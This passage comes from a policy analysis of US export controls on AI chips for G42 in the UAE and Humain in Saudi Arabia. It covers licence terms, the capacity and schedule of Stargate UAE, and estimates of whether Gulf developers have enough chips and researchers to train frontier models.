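G42 can therefore stay Emirati and apply for approval, as any other company in the UAE can. Becoming American might not be enough by itself, because on a strict reading BIS would still have to issue a notice or add G42 to the list of American companies, although it would be strange for BIS to refuse after making the suggestion.

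The rule also does not define a US company. EnterpriseAM lists several ways G42 might qualify, from registering in an American state to selling a majority stake. G42 could also put its most sensitive operations under American control, with a separate board. Registration would barely change who decides what G42 trains, while a majority sale could give that decision to an American owner.

The experts who spoke to EnterpriseAM offered three explanations for the clause:

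- Washington wanted to reward the UAE for its help in the war with Iran but keep a way out, for example if AI technology leaked to China.
- It wanted something to bargain with, since each renewal could become part of wider talks about the UAE's promised $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States.
- It wants a stake. The Trump administration has already taken one in Intel and a "golden share", which carries special control rights, in US Steel.

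The first two explanations account for the short deadline. Only the third explains why BIS would care about G42's nationality, but the administration has not publicly asked for a share of the company. BIS did not answer EnterpriseAM's questions, so choosing among the three explanations is guesswork.

G42 has at least considered a sale. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that it was thinking of selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*. Bloomberg reported on 4 September that the company had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, but did not name a buyer. In November G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the United States and kept its options under review, but it would not discuss specific plans.

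Selling a majority stake to American owners would harm G42's business in ways the sale price would not make up for. The company sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising them legal and political control over their data even when it is stored on G42's machines. American law lets police with a warrant obtain data from a US company wherever it is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the pitch.

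The UAE can also push back. G42's shareholders Microsoft and Silver Lake have influence in Washington and want chip shipments to continue, and Emirati money supports several leading American AI companies. An extension, perhaps for another short term, therefore seems more likely than either a majority sale by April or a complete loss of access, though the administration has already surprised specialists once.

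If the approval lapsed, G42 would presumably keep its existing chips, because the exemption covers exports and transfers, and the rule doesn't require companies to return hardware they imported lawfully. G42 would then need licences for replacements and for each new generation. Nvidia releases faster chips roughly every year, so a cluster that could train a competitive model in 2027 might be small by the standards of 2029.

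### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

The July rule did not benefit Saudi Arabia, which stays in group D:4. The November 2026 rule confirms that countries in that group need licences for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Humain's 2025 approval covers up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, and anything more requires another decision by the US government.

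The licence requirement depends on where the chips are going, so American companies also need licences for Saudi Arabia. xAI can ship as many chips as it likes to its own operations in Abu Dhabi, but not to the 500 MW data centre that Humain has agreed to build for it in Saudi Arabia. Filling that data centre would take several times as many chips as Humain's 2025 approval allows.

Other Gulf states could get terms like the UAE's. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) already treated the 2025 licences as a precedent for later deals, and Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template if Washington upgrades other Gulf states. An exact copy of that rule would not help Humain much, because the exemption for government agencies leaves out state-owned corporations such as Humain. BIS would have to name Humain individually, as it did with G42, and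 could attach a similar deadline.

### Do the terms limit what a company may train?

Almost all of the published terms concern who gets the chips and whom they serve. The July rule doesn't limit the size of a training run, require tests for dangerous capabilities or restrict what a developer does with the finished model. It even removes one restriction on use, since limits on exports for missile systems no longer apply to the UAE in the same way. The UAE's armed forces can now import AI chips without a licence, although the rest of Part 744, including its rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, still applies to them.

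BIS does regulate some training directly. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that a supplier may need a licence if it knows that a cloud company will use its chips to train models for customers from China or other embargoed countries, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covers chips already in a data centre. A foreign developer that trains such a model risks being put on the Entity List, America's export blacklist, even if it has broken no rule.

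The rule of November 2026 drops the need to show a military purpose. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the figures it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit figures:

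990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 chips, citing TechCrunch. That is far too few to train a frontier model, so a Gulf data centre could not quietly rent a Chinese developer enough chips to do so. The rule can cover chips already installed if their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

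BIS also counts computing power that goes to a non-Chinese customer if that customer trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one, as both Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) point out. This could affect a Gulf developer's own models, because Core42 would have to ask whether a large customer such as MBZUAI had Chinese clients. MBZUAI's open weights are a harder case, because Chinese companies can download them. US export law generally doesn't restrict published material, so this probably wouldn't count as providing a model, but Core42's lawyers might want to confirm that.

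*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025) notes that the withdrawn diffusion rule would have controlled the weights of advanced closed models. A companion provision would have extended American jurisdiction to some weights that developers produced abroad with American chips. If G42 had trained a large closed model in Abu Dhabi, it might have needed permission to send the weights to another country. BIS never enforced these controls, and the November rule formally abolished them.

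Limits on the number of chips affect training indirectly, since a developer with 35,000 chips can't do a run that needs 200,000. Humain still faces such a limit, but the July rule removed G42's, at least until April.

The unpublished terms could be stricter. The conditions on the 2025 licences, the promises Microsoft and G42 made in 2024, and the details of G42's tracking system might each restrict particular kinds of training. But when American officials describe these terms, they talk about keeping chips and computing power away from China, and they have not publicly mentioned a limit on how capable a model G42 or Humain may build.

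## Who gets to use the gigawatt campuses?

Most of the capacity that G42 and Humain have announced is for American companies. OpenAI is to use the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, and Humain builds data centres to order for cloud companies that buy their own chips. Local developers can expect a small share, though no official text gives its size. Little of the capacity exists yet, and in mid-November 2026 there was still no public sign that the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi had started running.

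### Who does what at Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the first 1 GW of a 5 GW campus planned for a site of about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Zanon points out that the rest of the campus is still only a plan.

G42 is paying for Stargate UAE's buildings, and its subsidiary Khazna is constructing them. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE* reports that Nvidia will supply its GB300 systems, Cisco will supply the networking, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is a partner in the project.

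It is less clear who owns the chips, which cost far more than the buildings. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists all the partners but doesn't say. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names G42 as the "likely" owner and OpenAI as the user, but adds that the right to buy the chips may belong to G42, Oracle or both.

The U.S. Department of Commerce said in May 2025 that the computing power of the whole campus was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that Washington would authorise only data centres that worked with operators it had approved. The National (2025) reported that his examples were Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

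That wording leaves some room for local developers. As G42's cloud company, Core42 may well count as an approved provider, and it could then rent machines to TII or MBZUAI. A person familiar with the UAE's plans told The National (2025) that "approved UAE entities will have access to the chips they need", but did not say which entities or how many chips.

Emirati organisations will also use OpenAI's models as customers. In November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC agreed to run GPT models on computers in the UAE, and the G42 company Inception42 signed a five-year agreement to spread OpenAI's technology through government, business and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. These deals let the UAE use frontier models without training any, but using the models does not give it a say in what else OpenAI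 does with the chips.

### Where the 80/20 split comes from

The UAE may reportedly import 500,000 chips a year, and the local share is usually given as 20%. That figure comes from two news reports based on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported it on 13 May 2025, while the two sides were still negotiating, according to the version in Fortune (2025). Two days later, Reuters gave the same numbers, citing two sources who described a preliminary agreement that would last at least until 2027 and possibly until 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025).

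Neither of the Commerce Department's texts on the agreement mentions a split, and the export rule of July 2026 sets no quota. The 20% figure is therefore credible as a term of a draft, and perhaps of a private understanding, but it is not a published rule.

G42 had no share at first. The first export licences covered only data centres that American companies would run, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. G42 received its own approval later.

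A share of the imports is also not the same as a share of the use. Epoch expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. If one GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s:

253,000 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 101,000 GB300s

That is almost G42's reported share for one year. If G42 owns these chips and they count towards its 20%, OpenAI will be using a year's worth of the "local" chips. The 80/20 split could be met in full without Inception's researchers getting any chips.

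The calculation also suggests that a shortage of data centers is limiting the UAE more than any chip quota. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 500,000 GB300s would need 1 GW of IT power. The campus is due to open with a fifth of that, more than a year and a half after the deal.

### Is the first phase running?

The campus is probably not in use yet, though the evidence is thin. In February 2026 the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange that the structures for the first 200 MW were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW*. The ambassador who announced the first batch of chips in May did not say which data centre they were for.

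Greg Jasmin, Khazna's chief commercial officer, gave the most detailed account in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In August he said workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings, placed equipment on the roofs and begun installation inside. Khazna still expected to hand over capacity to customers during 2026. The website UAE Preferred reported an earlier schedule with the first 200 MW online in the third quarter, so the project seems to have slipped by a few months but stayed within the year the partners originally promised.

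Epoch's page, updated on 18 November, lists the site's current capacity as 0 MW and projects 200 MW for 1 December. The latest satellite image is from 16 November 2025, so neither number is based on a recent view of the site. Epoch estimated the December date by comparing the site with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. A year ago, the Stargate buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. The Ajman project is now due in December, more than a year behind schedule, so Epoch expects the two to open at about the same time.

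Epoch projects that the site will reach its full 1 GW in January 2028, at a total cost of $37.9 billion. It would then hold the equivalent of about 2 million H100s. The last 800 MW would have seven times the computing power of the first 200 MW, presumably because they would contain newer chips.

Epoch's date of January 2028 for Stargate looks too early. Epoch assumes that Khazna takes a year and a half to build each 100 MW building and that work on eight more started at intervals from about December 2025. In August 2026, Jasmin put Khazna's total capacity in the UAE at around 300 MW in operation and almost 370 MW under construction or commissioning. If the 370 MW includes Stargate's first two buildings, only about 170 MW is left for everything else Khazna had under way in the country, including any of the eight later buildings. He expected the total to reach almost 700 MW by about October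 2027. Khazna would then have to open hundreds of megawatts more at Stargate within three months to meet Epoch's date.

Electricity is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Zanon reports that two state-backed companies are building a 1 GW gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centres. A solar and battery project that can deliver another 1 GW around the clock is due in 2027.

### Damage and delays from the war

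In March 2026, the month after the war with Iran began, Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). There are no reports of damage to Stargate UAE during the war.

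In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

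Jasmin says the war caused no delays, because Khazna had already bought the equipment and stored it at the site. All of Khazna's existing data centres kept running. He has an interest in reassuring customers, but the contractor's report from February, just before the attacks, supports his claim that the buildings were well advanced by then.

The later phases may change a great deal. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the plan for the campus, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls, and backup power and cooling, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase would continue with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under "continuous review".

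Spreading the chips across several sites makes each site a smaller target but makes the chips less useful for training. In a large training run the chips constantly exchange results, so they work best close together. Serving models to customers is easier to divide between sites. A local developer would probably lose less from dispersal than an American tenant that wanted the whole campus for one run, because G42's reported 100,000 chips a year would fit into about 200 MW, and Khazna says that single AI clusters in its future data centres could reach 250 MW.

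### Humain's customers

Humain plans 3 GW of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Martin (2026) in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* that part of the business is "build-to-suit for hyperscalers", who buy the chips themselves. Humain also sells access to AI models through its own cloud.

Leaving the chips to the customer saves Humain a lot of money. Amin puts the cost of building at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, or more than $30 billion for the full 3 GW. Epoch's estimate for Stargate UAE, which includes the chips, is about $38 million per megawatt. On these figures, a customer that brings its own computers pays for roughly two-thirds of the total. The customer also owns the computers, so Humain can't reassign them to its own researchers.

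The table lists Humain's main agreements. Amazon said in November 2025 that it planned to run up to 150,000 AI chips at a site in Riyadh. All 150,000 would need about 300 MW if each drew 2 kW. The figures for the unnamed client and Humain's own cloud come from an October 2026 agreement with Nvidia, described in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The table divides the chips in that agreement between the two in proportion to power.

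| Customer | Power | Chips | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW | – | – |
| Amazon | about 300 MW | up to 150,000 | – |
| Unnamed American client | 50 MW | about 15,000 | June 2027 |
| Nebius | up to 50 MW | – | late 2027 |
| Humain's own cloud | 34 MW | about 12,000 | 14 MW in late 2026, 20 MW in mid-2027 |

Humain's own cloud would get less than 4% of the power in these deals. If it also got all 18,000 chips that Humain and Nvidia announced in May 2025 as the first phase of their partnership, its share would rise only to about 7%. ALLaM's developers would have to share this capacity with the cloud's other customers, which include government bodies, businesses and AI companies.

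Many of the deals are not final. The Nvidia agreement covers 84 MW, but 70 MW of that depends on further contracts, and the Nebius agreement is only preliminary. DataVolt will own and operate the Nebius site at Oxagon, an industrial city within Neom, and Nebius will probably install its own Nvidia systems there, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. Humain would therefore neither own the building nor control Nebius's half of the computers, although news reports call this a Humain project. The opening date is also uncertain. In August Neom expected the first 100 MW in 2028, according to CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center*, but under the Nebius deal the first capacity would arrive in late 2027.

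Amin told Martin, "My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed." He had a reason to stress this, since he wants outside investors to provide 70% of Humain's financing and says they first ask who the customer will be. Six weeks later, Humain had a preliminary customer for half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon and had named nobody for the other half. His claim may be true of nearly finished sites, but it can't yet apply to all 3 GW.

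EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain is now targeting 1.7 GW for 2027. The deals in the table would total about 930 MW even if xAI's and Amazon's sites were finished by then. Humain has raised loans for even less. In November 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend up to SR1.1 billion (about $290 million) towards chips that would draw about 25 MW. It will lend another SR1.4 billion for substations and grid connections that could eventually support 1 GW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

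### What could shift the split

Local developers could get more computing capacity if an American customer left. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, it would keep them when OpenAI's contract ended. But after a five-year contract, for example, chips from late 2026 would be several generations behind, so G42 would gain much more if OpenAI left early. At Humain's built-to-order sites, a departing hyperscaler could sell its chips or, if the export rules allowed, take them with it.

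G42 might also fail to find tenants for the later phases. In October 2025, before the war, it was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and three chip companies about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Jasmin says "everybody was concerned" during the fighting about whether Khazna would keep building, but that customers have already leased all of the almost 700 MW it expects to have running in 2027. Spare capacity is therefore more likely in the phases after that. A local developer that took over an empty building would still need chips, which at the costs above would come to more than $2.5 billion for 100 MW.

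The state could easily order G42 or Humain to set capacity aside, because their chairmen are the UAE's national security adviser and the Saudi crown prince. Amin told Martin that if "His Royal Highness" asked him to speed up construction, he would "absolutely accelerate". Taking machines away from a customer would be much harder than speeding up construction. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the computers at Stargate UAE, so G42 could hardly use them unnoticed. Seizing them would break a contract with some of the UAE's most important American partners and put future chip deliveries at risk. A government that wanted a national training run would more likely reserve part of a new site before leasing the rest. The plans for military data centres inside mountains suggest that the UAE already intends to keep some capacity for itself.

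Finally, local developers can use clusters outside the campus. In 2023, G42 and the chipmaker Cerebras began building a network of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy. The first is in California, and the Jais team trained its original model there. Cerebras was also one of the three chip companies in talks to join the Abu Dhabi campus. Its chips are American too, so using them in the UAE would not free G42 from US export controls.

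## Could the local share of the chips train a frontier model?

The local share of the chips could probably support a single frontier training run, at least by 2025 standards. In three months, the first phase of Stargate UAE could perform about 40% more computation than xAI used for Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate. G42 and Humain could each buy 35,000 chips under their 2025 approvals, enough to perform about half of Grok 4's computation in the same period. But a laboratory needs far more computing power than its final training run uses, and the largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year.

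### From chips to a training run

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

training compute = H100-equivalents × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The speed is that of an H100 at 16-bit precision, 10^15 operations a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and 35% is a cautious figure. The run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that the original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days.

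For the whole first phase of Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI expects to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, this gives:

253,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The chip count seems sound. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) reports that the analyst firm TrendForce used the power draw of Nvidia's servers to estimate about 100,000 GB300s. In H100-equivalents, that is almost the same as the chip count.

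The table adds two other cases and shows how much the results change with utilisation and duration. The second case counts each chip as 2.53 H100s, the conversion rate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The third is a fifth of the full 1 GW cluster.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 days at 35% (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | 90 days at 20% | 180 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
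| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 253,000 | 6.9 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 35,000 GB300s | 89,000 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 0.5 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| 20% of Stargate UAE at 1 GW | 404,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.2 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

No Gulf developer is known to be able to use any of these clusters. OpenAI is set to use the first, the second is only a limit on purchases, and the third depends on unfinished buildings and on whether the reported 80/20 split applies to the use of the chips.

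Comparing chip-hours avoids the need to assume a utilisation rate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. The 35,000 GB300s would supply that many in 115 days, so they come closer to Grok 4 on this measure than in the table. The measures differ because Epoch's estimates of Grok 4's training compute and chip-hours together imply a utilisation of about 56%, which is high for a run of that size.

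### Is Grok 4 still the right comparison?

The leading developers have almost certainly trained models larger than Grok 4 since its release in July 2025, but the only figures for those models' training compute are informal. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A comment on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, gets the same number from about 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilization.

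That comment assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs twice as fast on an H100. Its author thinks most frontier developers now use it for the main phase of training. A Gulf developer could use it too, which would double every figure in the table. The first phase of Stargate UAE would then provide about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than Nesov's estimate for 2026, and the 35,000 GB300s would provide roughly as much compute as was used to train Grok 4.

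PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Those chips are from the same Nvidia generation as the ones going to Abu Dhabi. The first phase there should therefore be about as big as the cluster used for one of the best models of September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that 400,000 chips are planned for what comes next.

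However, a developer may not need the largest training run to get a very good model. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. If Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, 35,000 GB300s could do more than three times that much computation in 90 days.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was larger than models such as GPT-5 but not markedly better, and some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. Developers find such improvements by running experiments, which also need chips.

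### Experiments, customers and other claims on the chips

OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about 10% went to the final training runs of models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found similar proportions at two much smaller Chinese companies, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic training text, basic research and unreleased models.

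These shares are rough. Epoch AI cautions that the OpenAI figures come from investor documents that still contained projections for the last quarter of the year. The figures also measure spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending.

A 90-day run on a whole cluster uses a quarter of the cluster's compute for the year. That is close to MiniMax's share for final runs, so the table's figures are possible for a developer that has no customers and spends the other nine months on experiments. At OpenAI's share, final runs would get the equivalent of 35 days on the full cluster. For 35,000 GB300s, that is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, and it would have to cover all the models the developer released that year.

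A Gulf developer might need fewer experiments because it could copy what already works elsewhere. Denain and Wu considered this possibility for the Chinese companies. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai's is barely above OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

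The 35% utilisation assumption looks too high once reinforcement learning is included. The model has to generate long attempts at problems before it can learn from them, and generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning at the Chinese companies, compared with 15% to 35% for ordinary training. If a developer spent half of its 90 days on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, its total training compute would drop by more than a third.

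Serving customers would also take up some of the chips. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If G42 did the same and otherwise followed OpenAI's proportions, 35,000 GB300s would leave less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year for final training runs. That is still ten times the largest run by any Gulf developer so far, but below Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

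G42 has good reasons to put customers first. The project's official announcement, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), promises "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers from finished models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). At $2 per H100-hour, a typical rental price, a 90-day training run on 35,000 GB300s would cost G42 about $385 million in lost rent. Abu Dhabi could afford that, though G42's commercial managers might resent it.

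A developer can't simply count all its chips toward one training run. Each maker's chips need their own software, and in a typical large run all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next, so the slowest hold up the rest. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses which chips trained which model. A mixed fleet works well if each job stays on one kind of chip. G42 could, for example, serve customers on Cerebras machines and keep its Nvidia chips for training.

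Distance would cause a similar problem if the UAE spread a developer's chips over several sites. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) says that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan to disperse the campus.

### How long would a fixed cluster stay large enough?

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, a cluster that can just match today's largest training run will be able to supply a fifth of the compute used in the largest run a year from now, and 4% in two years.

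A cluster that starts out ahead gains a little time:

years until the frontier catches up = ln(cluster's run ÷ largest run) ÷ ln(5)

The first phase of Stargate UAE could perform 1.4 times the computation used to train Grok 4. At the rate frontier training runs are growing, that is a lead of about two and a half months. Counted from Grok 4's release, the lead ended in September 2025, when the buildings were still under construction.

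There isn't enough published data to confirm that the trend has continued since then. If it continued from Grok 4, the largest run would reach nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026, several times the informal estimates for this year's models. Either growth has slowed or Grok 4 was unusually large for its time. Nesov projects about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028. A fifth of the 1 GW cluster could do about 6% of that, or 11% with 8-bit arithmetic, which is roughly the size of the leading developers' runs in 2026.

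A developer could try to compensate by training for longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months (8.6 in its central estimate) don't make sense, because a team that started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. Extending a run from 90 days to 8.6 months nearly triples its compute. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it takes eight months to grow by that much, but the longer run also finishes more than five months later, so the developer gains only two or three months on the frontier.

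Buying more chips helps more, but not enough at the reported rate. If G42 received 100,000 chips a year and kept them all, its fleet would double in the second year and grow by half in the third. Because newer chips are faster, its computing power would grow more than that, but still by much less than fivefold.

Growth in frontier training compute may slow too. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch expects developers to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. A cluster that matched the largest run would then be able to supply 28% of the compute used in the largest run a year later, instead of 20%.

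### Are chips what holds each developer back?

Whether G42 can make one attempt at training a frontier model depends mainly on how many of its chips it keeps for Inception or MBZUAI instead of leasing them out. Its 2025 approval alone covers enough chips for a training run about 50 times the size of K2-V2's, the Gulf's largest so far, and since July 2026 it has been able to import more without a licence.

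Staying at the frontier would take far more chips. By Epoch's central estimates, the five leading American developers each had between 615,000 H100-equivalents (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) and 1.74 million (OpenAI) at the end of 2025. Matching SpaceXAI's total would take about 243,000 GB300s, or almost two and a half years of G42's reported share. That would cost roughly $18 billion, based on Epoch's cost estimate for Stargate UAE. The UAE could afford this, but G42 would need its exemption to last beyond April 2027, and its competitors would have added more computing power by the time it had installed the chips.

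**Humain** has a more immediate shortage of chips. It has announced about 12,000 for its own cloud by mid-2027. If they are comparable to GB300s, using them all for a 90-day training run would provide about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the compute used to train Grok 4. That would leave no chips for the cloud's paying customers during the run. Even with the full 35,000 chips that its American approval allows, Humain would have less computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2023, which Epoch estimates at 103,000 H100-equivalents.

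**TII** is the hardest to judge because its current chip supply isn't public. Its largest run, Falcon 180B, would take about a day and a half on 35,000 GB300s. TII may have come to prefer small models partly because it lacked chips. But it could rent chips from Core42 or perhaps import its own, so if Abu Dhabi wanted a run ten times the size of Falcon 180B, TII could probably get enough chips for it. That run would take about 14 days on the same cluster.

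## Can a developer with chips but few researchers catch up?

A small team with plenty of chips can probably get within four to seven months of the frontier by starting from another developer's open-weight model. Matching the best models would take a stronger team than any Gulf developer seems to have, but a developer with enough money can hire one. Meta had fallen well behind by mid-2025, hired researchers at enormous cost, and was close to the frontier again within a year.

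### How large are the teams?

None of the four developers seems to publish how many people work on its models, so author lists are the best guide. TII's 2023 paper on Falcon had 14 authors. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan et al., 2025), which describes a reasoning model from MBZUAI, lists 31. DeepSeek's papers name about 200 people, and OpenAI has thousands of employees. The comparison is rough because author lists leave out some engineers and include minor contributors.

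TII has recruited both locally and from abroad. Its chief AI researcher, Hakim Hacid, came from Zayed University in the UAE in 2022, according to TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Appoints Dr. Hakim Hacid Chief Researcher* (2024). According to the online directory labindex, he had also worked at Bell Labs, and Ebtesam Almazrouei, once TII's acting chief AI researcher, has left. Others who built Falcon left too, including Julien Launay, Daniel Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier, who co-wrote the Falcon paper and founded the company Adaptive ML in 2023. TII's training runs have not grown since then, which could be due to these departures or to a shortage of chips.

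MBZUAI has opened laboratories where researchers already live. In May 2025 it launched its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) with a new lab in Sunnyvale, California, alongside sites in Paris and Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI, 2025). Hector Liu, who runs the California lab, was a core contributor to K2 Think. IFM's *About the Institute of Foundation Models* calls Abu Dhabi the headquarters but doesn't say how many people work at each site, so it is hard to tell how much know-how Abu Dhabi would keep if the California staff left for richer companies nearby. MBZUAI also funds joint research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. This should bring it ideas and contacts, but not the staff for a long training run.

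Inception's team is less visible, and it has shared the work on Jais with MBZUAI and Cerebras. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Martin that a frontier model needs two scarce things, computing power and researchers with "depth and know-how". Humain used about 4,000 chips for ALLaM, and Amin says the project taught his team how the transformer works. Google's researchers published the transformer, now the standard design for language models, in 2017.

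### Why is following easier than leading?

A follower can skip many of the experiments that take up most of a leading developer's research computing. It knows the target is reachable, it can read how others got close, and it can compare its half-finished model with a finished one.

The compute needed to reach a fixed level also falls over time. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve it about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months:

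compute after t months ≈ original compute × 2^(−t/8)

If GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train in August 2025, a developer could reach the same level a year later with about 2.3 × 10^25. A cluster of 35,000 GB300s can do ten times that smaller amount in 90 days. The reduction can be larger in individual cases. In Epoch AI's index, a DeepSeek model from May 2025 matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the compute. But the two models come from different companies, so some of the reduction may be due to DeepSeek's skill rather than progress over those three months.

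Waiting makes it cheaper to match last year's frontier models, but the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. A follower's other advantages also shrink as it nears the frontier, because leading developers keep their newest methods secret.

### Training from scratch on published methods

A developer can adopt a published design, collect public and synthetic text, choose the training recipe through small trials, and then do the full training run, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then has complete control of the weights and staff who can train another model. MBZUAI trained K2-V2 and K2 Horizon this way.

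This is the most expensive of the four routes and seems to save little compute. *K2-V2* claims that its model approaches the performance of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the two models took about the same amount of compute to train.

Published papers also omit details, especially the practice problems and the mix of training text. In the comparison on Hugging Face, K2 Horizon's flagship scores 34.0% on a simulated bank job, close to the Chinese model GLM-5.2's 34.6%. On CritPt's physics research problems, the flagship scores 8.6% and GLM-5.2 scores 20.9%. MBZUAI evidently learned to train a model to use tools, but it has not yet learned to make one good at hard physics.

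### Building on foreign open weights

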